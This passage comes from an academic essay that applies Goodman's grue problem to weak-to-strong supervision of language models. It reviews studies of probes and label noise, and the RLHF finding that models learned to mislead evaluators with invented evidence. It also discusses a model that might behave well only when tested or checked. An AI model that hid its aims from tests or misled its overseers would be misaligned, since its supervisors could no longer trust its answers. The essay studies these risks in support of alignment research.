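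Arvan holds that the argument also applies to examining the model's internal workings. Researchers may find that a certain pattern of activity accompanies honest answers in every case they have studied, but they must still extrapolate to other cases. He concludes that no research can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves according to human values.

Arvan goes further and says that if models were misaligned, we would probably find out only after they had caused harm. Underdetermination does not support this claim, because infinitely many harmful rules and infinitely many harmless ones fit the tests, and without some way of weighting them we cannot say which kind is more probable. Arvan instead argues that hiding bad aims is often the best way to achieve them, so a model that can recognize tests might behave well in them to hide its aims. This is an argument about causes,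 and whether it is right does not depend on what we think about grue.

### Emeralds, calculators and colleagues

If Arvan's argument shows that testing cannot support trust in a language model, it shows the same about almost everything else people trust. An eight-digit calculator can add 10¹⁶ different pairs of numbers. Checking them all at one pair per second would take more than 300 million years, and the calculator might still start giving wrong answers the next day. A colleague's twenty years of honesty also fit the rule "be honest until you control the pension fund", but nobody concludes from such possibilities that calculators and colleagues are unreliable.

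Arvan's own remedy has the same problem. He suggests that we can keep AI systems adequately aligned only the way we keep people aligned, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But every record of deterrence working so far also fits the rule "punishment deters until 2030". If we may reasonably expect deterrence to keep working despite this, then finite evidence can support a prediction, and Arvan needs another reason to dismiss the evidence from tests.

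A consistent sceptic can accept all this and say that we have no good reason to trust calculators either. Hume said something similar about our expectation that bread will nourish us. Showing that the argument applies to everything does not identify a false step in it, but it does mean that the argument cannot help an engineer choose between relying on a student and relying on a human reviewer. It casts equal doubt on both, and on the prediction that the student will fail.

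### Equal weights are a preference too

The count becomes a sceptical argument only when we give every rule the same probability. Doing so implies very definite opinions, even though it may look like having none. Suppose every emerald is either green or blue and we give equal probability to every way of colouring them. However many green emeralds we have already seen, we should then be more than 99.8% sure that between 450 and 550 of the next thousand will be green. Someone who claims to know nothing about emeralds can't justify that much confidence.

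There are also other ways to treat possibilities equally. Suppose the first seven of the ten yes-or-no questions are all answered "yes". If each of the 1,024 rules starts with the same probability, the eighth answer is "yes" with probability 1/2. But we could instead give equal probability to each possible number of "yes" answers, from none to ten, and divide it equally among the rules with that number. The probability that the eighth answer is "yes" is then 8/9, so this method, unlike the first, allows us to learn from experience.

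The sceptic can rightly answer that if we reverse the meanings of "yes" and "no" for the last three questions, the second method gives a probability of 8/9 to the opposite answer. Equal weights on all 1,024 rules are the only weights that no such relabelling can change, so they alone avoid favouring a vocabulary. But they do this by making the answers to different questions independent, so that no answer is evidence about any other. That is a strong assumption about the world, and the sceptic has given no more reason to accept it than to accept its rivals.

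Ebtekar and colleagues do not accept equal weights either. They point out that molecules can form simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would have been more common than others since life began. Following an idea of Schurz's, they prefer what a learner can easily access.

A slight bias can be enough if the tests continue. Suppose one creature in a million is born to return whatever number it receives, and the rest compute functions chosen at random. Each daily test eliminates about 18 in 19 of the rest, so the creatures that return their number make up about 12% of the survivors after four days and 71% after five.

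### Reasons without proof

The sceptic has shown that without a prior preference, no argument from the data can establish that one prediction is better than another. But this counts as a failure only if a reason has to persuade a learner with no preferences, and such a learner could not draw any conclusion from any data. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, argue that treating hypotheses unequally is therefore not a fault in itself. Whether it is a fault depends on which hypotheses the learner favours and whether favouring them makes the learner more accurate.

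Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, accepts that no programming language is inherently simpler than the others, since each is the simplest when we describe the others in terms of it. He still expects learning to succeed if the learner gives some probability to every hypothesis it can describe, because observations will keep eliminating false ones. Muhlstein concludes that all learning starts from a guess, and that we can measure how much a learner improves on that guess but not how reliable the learner is in absolute terms.

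These replies make it reasonable for us to expect green emeralds, although they would not persuade someone who had always projected "grue". That may be enough for an engineer, who already wants correct answers and does not need to convince a learner with different standards that correct answers are better. But her good reasons for preferring the truth concept do not show that the learner shares her preference.

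### The doubt that remains about labels

Even if we accept these replies and dismiss rules with arbitrary dates, the supervisor concept is still a serious rival to the truth, because the supervisor's mistakes also follow a pattern. The more readily a student extends the patterns it finds in its labels, the more likely it is to learn those mistakes. An engineer can therefore doubt that the student has learned the truth without doubting induction.

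The comparison with calculators and colleagues also depends on checks that may be missing here. We trust calculators partly because different models agree and because a wrong total tends to cause problems later, such as a bill that does not match or a shelf that does not fit. Employers trust an accountant partly because auditors examine some of her books without telling her which. If she always knew which books they would examine, a perfect record on those would be much weaker evidence about the others.

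Muhlstein's learner and the imaginary creatures can improve only through tests on cases where the competing rules give different answers, as in Schulte's and Schurz's arguments. If nobody can recognize the correct answer in such a case, the test can't correct a preference for the supervisor's errors or a reasonable preference for the truth that is too weak.

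## Experiments on which concept trained models learn

Researchers can measure a student's preference between concepts, whether or not anything justifies it, by using tasks where they know the correct answers. They train the student on labels that fit both the truth and a rival concept equally well, or that favour the supervisor's mistakes, and then test it on cases where the truth and the rival give different answers. The results depend heavily on the rival. Students often fail to learn the mistakes of a small language model, but they easily learn other rivals, especially an opinion stated in the question or a pattern common in human writing.

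### Students of smaller models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues experimented with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, which they converted to yes-or-no questions, and on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move. They also tested reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer.

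The student was more accurate than its supervisor in almost every setting, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely. On the language tasks it was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. In reward modelling it was usually about 10%.

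A student with a positive PGR may still have copied some of its supervisor's mistakes, so Burns and colleagues also measured how often the two gave the same answer. This agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share wrong answers on at least 10% of questions, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. However, two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so some shared mistakes may only mean that both models found the same questions hard.

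Changes during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment, which the experimenters could identify only by using the correct answers, raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling. These students seem to have moved towards the truth and then towards the supervisor's mistakes, as we would expect if a student starts with a limited preference for the truth and each separating case counts against it. Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited training data would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

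Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and training rewarded doing so. Large pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones, at least when training data is limited.

Burns and colleagues strengthened this tendency by adding a confidence loss to the training, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student mostly stopped agreeing with the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings it matched the correct answers more often than the kind of labels it had trained on.

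The confidence loss favours the student's own predictions, whether or not they are correct. It helps when those predictions are better than the supervisor's. It slightly reduced the accuracy of smaller students and did little when student and supervisor were close in size.

To check whether the students had relied on correct answers in their pretraining text, Burns and colleagues ran a test with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the pictures. The student used representations from a network that had learned from images without labels. It was right on 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's answers and 74.9% when trained on correct answers, which gives a PGR of about 42%. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor without having seen correct answers in pretraining.

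### Errors that are easy to copy

Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student trained on them. Burns and colleagues showed this with science questions and simple classifiers that used features from a language model. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. After training on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, it became much more accurate than its labels.

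They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student became about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flipping, so it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The kind of error also mattered when they trained whole language models. In one test they flipped the labels of the longest questions, a pattern that a model can easily detect. The students began to copy these errors much sooner than those of a small model. With random errors, accuracy on the true answers often improved throughout training.

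In the most direct test, Burns and colleagues ended every question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. The student could then match every label by repeating the opinion. Its average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to under 5%.

The student, the task and the supervisor's accuracy were the same as before, so the student's knowledge of the correct answers was also unchanged. The only difference was that the supervisor concept was now very easy to express. It might also be easy to express for a future model that predicts people well, though that model would have to work out its human supervisor's opinion itself.

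Making the truth more prominent can also help. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

### Models trained to err for Bob

A model can represent the correct answer internally and still give a wrong one. Researchers look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit linear probes to models before and after the models trained on a supervisor's flawed labels. The probes' average accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers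 easier to read from the model. Models fine-tuned on correct labels reached 82%.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to produce 96 models that make known errors on some questions. The training label was correct if the question contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic error if it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob's label marks a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. In the dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's label depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

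They then trained probes on questions with Alice's name. For these questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one and fit every label. The two can differ on questions with Bob's name, so testing the probe on those questions can reveal which one it learned.

The probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between following Bob's mistakes and following the truth. When the probes were trained only on the easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, that method still recovered 75% of the gap. Its AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

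A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and the result depended on which layer the probe was fitted to. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. A probe fitted to a late layer could therefore give perfect results on Alice's questions and wrong ones on Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels for Bob's questions and tested them on Alice's questions. Again, the probes did not switch to following the model's output. This is good evidence that probes learn a stable feature of the question rather than what the model is about to answer. It is weaker evidence that they learn the truth rather than Bob's mistakes, because probes trained on those mistakes tended to keep reproducing them.

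The models also had an advantage that a student of a fallible supervisor may lack. Half of their fine-tuning taught them to answer correctly whenever they saw Alice's name, so they needed to represent the truth to do well in training.

### Consistency does not single out the truth

If labels can't be trusted, it would be useful to find the truth in a model without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Collin Burns et al., 2022), published a year before the weak-to-strong experiments, proposed a method for doing this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

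For each question, CCS gives the model two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's internal numbers for each text and outputs a probability that the text is true. If the two probabilities are p and r, the loss for that question is:

(p − (1 − r))² + (the smaller of p and r)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. CCS looks for the probe with the lowest total loss over all the questions. It needs no correct answers except to decide at the end which of the probe's two answers means "true". The proposal depended on the claim that few features of a language model besides its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

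Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions. For example, a probe can set p = 1 and r = 0 when a question has an odd number of words, and p = 0 and r = 1 otherwise. The probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero for every question. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be turned into a probe for any other feature without changing its loss. The construction flips the first probe's answers wherever they differ from the chosen feature. We can define the supervisor concept from the truth concept in the same way.

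The proof does not show that CCS will find such a feature in practice. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and the training method may favour another. In one experiment to test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Without these words, CCS and two other unsupervised methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones fairly well. With them, the methods' accuracy fell to chance (50%). The other two methods sorted the texts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

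Real data is unlikely to contain such an obvious distraction, so in the next experiment the added text was an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion, not the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general, and the model had to infer what she would think of each example. On the topic where her views made a difference, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion. All the probes had the same data and differed only in their random starting values.

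Alice's opinion closely parallels the supervisor concept, since it is another person's answer to the same question. The experiments show that consistency cannot rule out Alice's opinion, because a person's opinions can be as consistent as the facts. But the unsupervised methods had no labels pointing them to the reviews' sentiment, so their failure does not mean that a student trained on mostly correct labels would also follow Alice.

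Mallen and colleagues also tested CCS. Their probes rarely followed the model's output when trained only on Alice's easy questions, where the name never changed. Training CCS on all the questions, with both names, reduced the average share of the gap it recovered from 54% to 15%. A likely reason is that the difference between Alice and Bob had become a prominent feature of the data, as "Banana" and "Shed" had been.

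### Following instructions or resembling ordinary text

The concept that competes with the truth can come from something other than the labels. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to choose which of two replies follows an instruction better. They tested these reward models on 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a set of training examples with a different set of test examples.

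Some of the shifts were smaller than intended. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python programming chose the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. It may have learned to follow instructions, but it could also have learned to choose the reply that an ordinary, helpful text would contain, since in both subjects that is usually also the reply that follows the instruction.

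Clymer and colleagues designed other tests to separate the two. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and tells the responder not to use capital letters, although using them would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the disobedient reply when a reward was offered for it. They also tended to prefer accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured replies that repeated common human misconceptions.

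To find out what the models had learned, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a rule that ignores the training. The rule chooses the reply with the lower perplexity, which means the one to which the original language model assigns a higher probability per token. The 30-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of the test examples but was right on 66%.

The model had not necessarily learned to measure perplexity. If it had, it should have followed the rule most closely after training on data where the rule worked well, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggested instead, on weak evidence, that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, are more prominent to the model and also tend to make a reply less surprising.

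Larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose mistakes. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger students copied fewer mistakes. This may be because a small language model's errors are unlike anything in the pretraining text, whereas the perplexity rule reflects how people usually write, which a larger model has probably learned more about.

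Methods that worked on the models' internal representations generalized better than ordinary fine-tuning, but even the best was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts. Clymer and colleagues chose those 15 partly because ordinary fine-tuning failed on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in normal use.

### Training for human approval

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This rewards the chatbot for whatever people approve of, including wrong answers that look right.

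*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how approval and correctness changed under this kind of training. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The experimenters tried two reward models for this task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, the model wrote programs.

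The experimenters did not have enough human ratings of the programs to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the experimenters rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward is a good example of a supervisor concept. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

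People then judged answers the models gave before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passage, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
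| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. On the passages, the trained models defended wrong choices with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

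This is the clearest case here of training that moved models towards a human supervisor's errors. However, Wen and colleagues used fairly small models, with about seven billion parameters, that may not have known the correct answers to many of the questions. A student cannot choose the truth concept on a question it cannot answer. Reinforcement learning also differs from training on fixed labels, because the model tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well, so the model can find mistakes that the supervisor would approve but that appear nowhere in the original ratings.

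Wen and colleagues also tested a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger. The probe did no better than chance on their own models. Errors that researchers install on purpose may be easier to detect than errors that develop during ordinary training, which is a reason for caution about the results with Alice and Bob.

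### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

A student can also fail to learn either concept. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) examines questions on which the supervisor is uncertain and the student is confidently wrong. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", although the measure does not require any intent on the student's part. A student that copied its supervisor would be uncertain on these questions too, so the confidence must come from something other than copying.

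Osooli and colleagues compared four ways of training a stronger model (the student) with a weaker one (the supervisor), including ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on two datasets of human preferences about chatbot replies. These mistakes were most strongly associated with the variance of the student's confidence across examples. How closely the student's confidence followed the supervisor's was a weaker predictor. Some patterns reversed between the two datasets, which Osooli and colleagues take as a sign that it also matters where the supervisor is uncertain.

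This complicates the confidence loss, which makes a student more confident in its own answers. That helped Burns and colleagues' students where their answers were better than the labels, but a student can also be confident and wrong. High variance may be a useful warning sign of mistakes, but Osooli and colleagues did not show that reducing it would prevent them.

### Choosing supervisors and labels

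If students copy some kinds of error and not others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn linearly. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. In the first, the student cannot represent the supervisors' largest errors, so it does not learn them.

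Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data cannot always reveal whether training on a supervisor will help. Suppose every input has three features, u, z and v, each of which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. Now consider two possible rules for the correct answer:

| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
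|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its supervisor under the first rule and better under the second. But the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are identical in both cases, so an engineer can't work out which case she is in from any amount of such data. She could with some correct labels. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels she needs to choose among several supervisors depends on how many relevant differences between the resulting students remain unsettled, not on how complex the student's representation is.

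Another approach is to keep one supervisor and discard its least reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether a supervisor's answer is correct from the supervisor's internal state at the end of its answer. They trained this network on a set of questions with known answers, used it to score the supervisor's labels on other sets, and trained the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

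On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge, about 98% of the trusted labels were correct. In one test, the supervisor answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and a student 13 times its size answered 73.8% correctly before any training. Training on randomly chosen labels from the supervisor raised the student's accuracy only to 74.7%. Training on the trusted labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. In six of the eight supervisor-student pairs, the trusted labels did as well as correct labels or better, by a statistical test.

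Filtering removes most of the separating cases from the training data, so the remaining labels do little to distinguish the truth concept from the supervisor concept. The students still answered new questions far more accurately than the supervisor, so they learned few of its mistakes. But they were already much more accurate than the supervisor before training, and nothing in the questions made its mistakes easy to predict.

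The filter gave a smaller advantage on competition mathematics, where only about 69% of the labels it kept were correct. An eight-billion-parameter student reached 26.6% with trusted labels, 26.0% with randomly chosen labels from the same supervisor and 27.4% with correct labels. The filter was also less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. To use the filter, engineers must have correct answers to similar questions and assume that the signs of a correct answer are the same in both sets of questions.

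### When students favour the truth

Students in these experiments came closest to the truth when they started with a lot of knowledge about the task and the supervisor's errors were random or unfamiliar. Removing wrong labels also helped, as did stopping training before the student learned them. Students came closest to the supervisor concept when the supervisor's errors followed an obvious pattern or its answer appeared in the question. Rewarding students for human approval had a similar effect. The comparison between model and human supervisors is less certain, because the studies also used different tasks and training methods.

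These results fit the idea that pretraining text shapes a student's preference, as we would expect from an account based on entrenchment. Clymer and colleagues' reward models seem to have learned to favour the kind of reply that people usually write, which is often but not always correct, so the results do not suggest that the text mainly entrenches truth. They also count somewhat against the view that models will learn truth because it is the more natural category, since a person's opinion can be just as natural to a model that has learned from human writing.

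Simplicity also explains part of the pattern, if it is measured relative to what the student already has. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the question, the supervisor concept became very simple, and the students' advantage over their supervisors almost disappeared. This is evidence that students choose concepts by simplicity, but it counts against treating simplicity as a general reason to expect the truth.

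Trained models regularly do better than chance on new questions, so the sceptic's equal weighting of rules describes them poorly. But their preference for one rule over another can be weak. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the random starting values, some probes learned the topic of a text and others learned what Alice would say about it.

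## Checking the preference where humans cannot judge the answers

In all these experiments, the researchers could score the student because they had the correct answers. Engineers who want to use a student on questions that no human can answer can test it only on questions people can check. They then have to decide whether a good record on those questions is a reason to trust its other answers. That is another inference from observed to unobserved cases, so Goodman's riddle applies to it too.

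### Two hypotheses that pass every test

Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions about computer code and experts confirm every answer. The student may always answer truthfully, or it may answer truthfully only where people can check and give the supervisor's answer everywhere else. Because people can check every test question, both hypotheses predict correct answers to all of them, so no result changes the odds between the two.

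A student could satisfy the second hypothesis, the split hypothesis, by following one short rule: "give the answer that careful people would reach after checking as thoroughly as they can". The hypothesis sounds as contrived as "all emeralds are grue", but this rule contains no date and no list of checkable questions. Christiano and colleagues' improved human simulators follow this rule.

Tests are still useful, because they eliminate other hypotheses. Suppose an engineer assigns a probability of 30% to the truth hypothesis, 10% to the split hypothesis and 60% to the hypothesis that the student copies ordinary code reviewers' mistakes. Copied mistakes would show up in many of the 1,000 answers, so a perfect record practically rules out the last hypothesis. The other two keep their odds of 3 to 1, so the probability of the truth hypothesis rises to 75%. The tests have more than doubled her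 confidence, but a million more correct answers could not raise it above 75%. To go higher, she needs a reason to think the split hypothesis was less likely from the start, or some other kind of evidence.

She might point to earlier students whose answers turned out to be right when people learned to check them years later. Their record refutes any version of the split hypothesis on which those students gave wrong answers to whatever people could not check at the time. But people did eventually check those answers, so the record also fits a version on which students give wrong answers only to questions whose answers nobody ever checks.

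### Jackson's condition

Frank Jackson's 1975 paper *Grue* begins with a simple rule of induction. If all the Fs that are H have been G, we may infer that all Fs are G, whether or not they are H. In the notebook example, the Fs are emeralds, H is "examined before t" and G is "green". Jackson added a condition to the rule instead of restricting it to a special list of predicates. We may not use the rule if we know that the Fs in our sample would not have been G had they not been H.

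The condition also excludes an ordinary mistake. Suppose someone has seen only red lobsters, because all of them had been cooked. Those lobsters would not have been red if they had not been cooked, so she can't conclude that living lobsters are red. The condition allows "green" for emeralds but excludes "grue", because a green emerald that nobody had examined before t would have been bleen.

Peter Godfrey-Smith turned this into a point about sampling in *Goodman’s Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003). Scientists already know that how they collect a sample can affect what they find in it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 16* illustrates the problem with a ruler whose subjects are miserable except while she is looking at them. Every subject she has observed was happy, so she concludes that they all are. The date on which an emerald is examined similarly affects whether it is grue, although examining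 it does not change its colour. A sample in which every emerald is grue therefore does not indicate whether the others are.

Godfrey-Smith's version of the inference develops work by Jackson, Robert Pargetter and Alexis Burgess. To conclude that all Fs are G, we need two premises:

- All the Fs we have observed are G.
- There is no other property C such that every observed F has C, some Fs lack C, and the observed Fs are G because they have C.

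Statisticians call a property like C a confounder. For the lobsters, it is having been cooked, and for the grue emeralds, it is having been examined before t. (Godfrey-Smith does not count G itself, or stronger and weaker versions of G, as a confounder.)

The second premise is probably too strict. Crows are black because their feathers are rich in melanin, but a few albino crows lack it. Melanin is therefore a confounder, so under this premise we may not infer from any number of black crows that all crows are black. That conclusion is false, but someone who had seen thousands of black crows and no albinos would have had good reason to draw it.

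### Disputes about the condition

Dorst objected that people who grew up with "grue" could have a different standard of similarity, by which an unexamined emerald would have been grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, distinguishes this from the objection that we cannot know what colour the emerald would have been without assuming that colour does not depend on examination. Warren answers that we know the colour from physics, chemistry and optics. People arrived at those theories by seeking the best explanation of a very wide range of observations, so we can use them to judge a newly invented predicate without circular reasoning.

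Dorst's grue speaker accepts all the same facts as we do, so his objection does not depend on a disagreement about physics. Warren replies that anyone who uses "similar" and "would" so differently means something else by them, and so is not contradicting us. He adds that if similarity were entirely subjective, and scientists' predictions depended on it, the results would be absurd. This seems a good defence for people who already share a scientific picture of the world. The sceptic can still ask what justified that picture, and Warren grants that the full answer is long.

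Philosophers who accept some version of the condition also disagree about what a person needs in order to rely on it. As Warren explains, Jackson required knowledge that the emerald would still have been green, Godfrey-Smith requires only that this is true, and others require only that the person believes it. Schramm (2014) takes the last view in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*. On his account, observing that an emerald is green confirms something about unexamined emeralds only if we accept that this one would have been green if nobody had examined it. Nobody can consistently accept that it would have been both green and grue, so the same person can't use the notebook to confirm both generalizations.

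### What to project and what the student has learned

Suppose an expert examines a program and correctly reports that it has no security flaw. If she had known less about programming, the program would still have had no flaw, but she might not have been able to confirm it. Her competence therefore affects whether she approves the answer, but not whether it is true.

This is a reason to prefer the truth concept when we extend what we have learned from questions she could judge. For example, programs that check the length of every input may have been free of a certain flaw in all the cases she could judge. We can project this to longer programs, because the checks would have prevented the flaw no matter who read the code. She also approved all of these programs, but she did so because she could follow the code, so we should not expect her to approve a program she cannot follow. Jackson's condition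 separates truth from her approval without requiring us to say which concept is simpler or more natural.

It does not follow that the student prefers the truth. To judge the student, the engineer has to apply the condition to a different inference, from "all the answers we checked were correct" to "all the student's answers are correct". She must ask whether each checked answer would still have been correct if nobody had been able to check that question. It would have been if the student has learned the truth concept. But if the student has learned to say what careful people would conclude, it would have given the different conclusion they would have reached. The engineer therefore cannot apply the condition until she knows which of the two the student has learned, which was her original question.

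Godfrey-Smith's second premise leads to the same difficulty. Let C be the property of being a question that careful people can answer. All the checked answers are to questions with C, and some other questions lack it. We still have to determine whether the checked answers are correct because people could answer those questions, and this is where the split hypothesis and the truth hypothesis differ.

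The weaker versions of the condition do not help the engineer. If belief is enough, as Schramm allows, two engineers with the same test results can reach opposite conclusions because they started with different beliefs about the student. If truth is enough, she may be entitled to trust the student but unable to tell that she is.

We know from separate experiments that boiling turns lobsters red. An engineer could look for similar causal knowledge by changing what people would conclude while keeping the facts the same. She might add comments that mislead reviewers into thinking a program has a flaw, without changing what the program does. If the student now reports a flaw, its answer depends on what reviewers would think. If it does not, that is evidence it was not simulating those reviewers. The engineer knows the correct answer because she made the change herself, so the experiment covers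 only deceptions that someone has thought of. A student that simulated a person who knew all those tricks would also pass.

### Choosing the questions at random

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth argues against grue using probabilities, without any claim about what would have happened. He assumes that we sample at random, so every order of examining the emeralds is equally probable. He also assumes that colour is independent of observation, meaning that learning which emeralds are green would tell us nothing about when we will examine them. It follows that two sequences are equally probable if they have the same number of green emeralds and the same number of blue ones.

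Suppose we are going to examine n emeralds, k of them before t. If they are all grue, the first k will be green and the rest blue. This is only one of the possible orders of k green emeralds and n − k blue ones, and they are all equally probable. So before we examine any:

P(all grue) ≤ 1 ÷ (number of ways to choose k things from n)

With ten emeralds, five examined before t, there are 252 orders, so the probability is at most about 0.4%. With twenty emeralds, five examined before t, it is at most 1 in 15,504. No such limit applies to "all emeralds are green", since a sequence of green emeralds has only one order.

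A grue speaker might copy the argument by assuming that all orders of grue and bleen emeralds are equally probable. Neth shows that random sampling does not imply this. Suppose we are about to examine two emeralds, one before t and one after, and we are 60% sure that both are blue and 40% sure that both are green. We then learn that a particular emerald is grue, which means that it is either green and comes first or blue and comes second. Since we think it is probably blue, we should now be 60% sure that it comes second. Learning that it is green would not have changed the probability that it comes second. This difference does not depend on which words we treat as basic. A sceptic can still deny that colour is independent of observation, but Neth thinks this amounts to believing in an inexplicable correlation between an emerald's colour and when someone picks it up.

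The argument carries over to students when the engineers can choose at random which answers to check. If the student cannot predict which answers they will check, it would be a remarkable coincidence for its correct answers to be exactly those. Random checks also give a limit on the error rate. If a student is wrong on at least 1% of a large set of questions, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

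But engineers cannot choose at random from a set that includes questions nobody can check. Difficulty affects whether people can check an answer, and it may also affect whether the student gets it right. Neth describes a similar case in which green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and lie closer to the surface. Miners would find the green ones first, and a long run of green emeralds would be poor evidence about the color of those deeper down.

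Random checks are therefore most useful for questions that experts can answer given enough time. Suppose experts could eventually settle 80% of the questions a student will face. If the student correctly answers 300 questions chosen at random from that 80%, an engineer might reasonably assume an error rate below 1% for that part. But the checks don't cover the other 20%, so the overall error rate could be almost 21%.

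### Supervisors made weak on purpose

Experimenters can imitate the problem by using a supervisor who cannot answer questions that the experimenters can. Burns and colleagues, for example, used small models as supervisors. The experimenters can then check the student's answers to the hardest questions, which the supervisor cannot judge.

Success with one weak supervisor shows only that one student went beyond one limit. If experimenters repeated the test with supervisors at many levels, and each time the student correctly answered questions beyond its supervisor's competence, the results would support what Goodman called an overhypothesis, that students go beyond their supervisors' limits wherever those limits are. The limit of human expertise would then be one more case. These experiments would be stronger evidence than a long record of ordinary tests, because each could have shown the student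 falling back on its supervisor's opinion once the supervisor could no longer judge.

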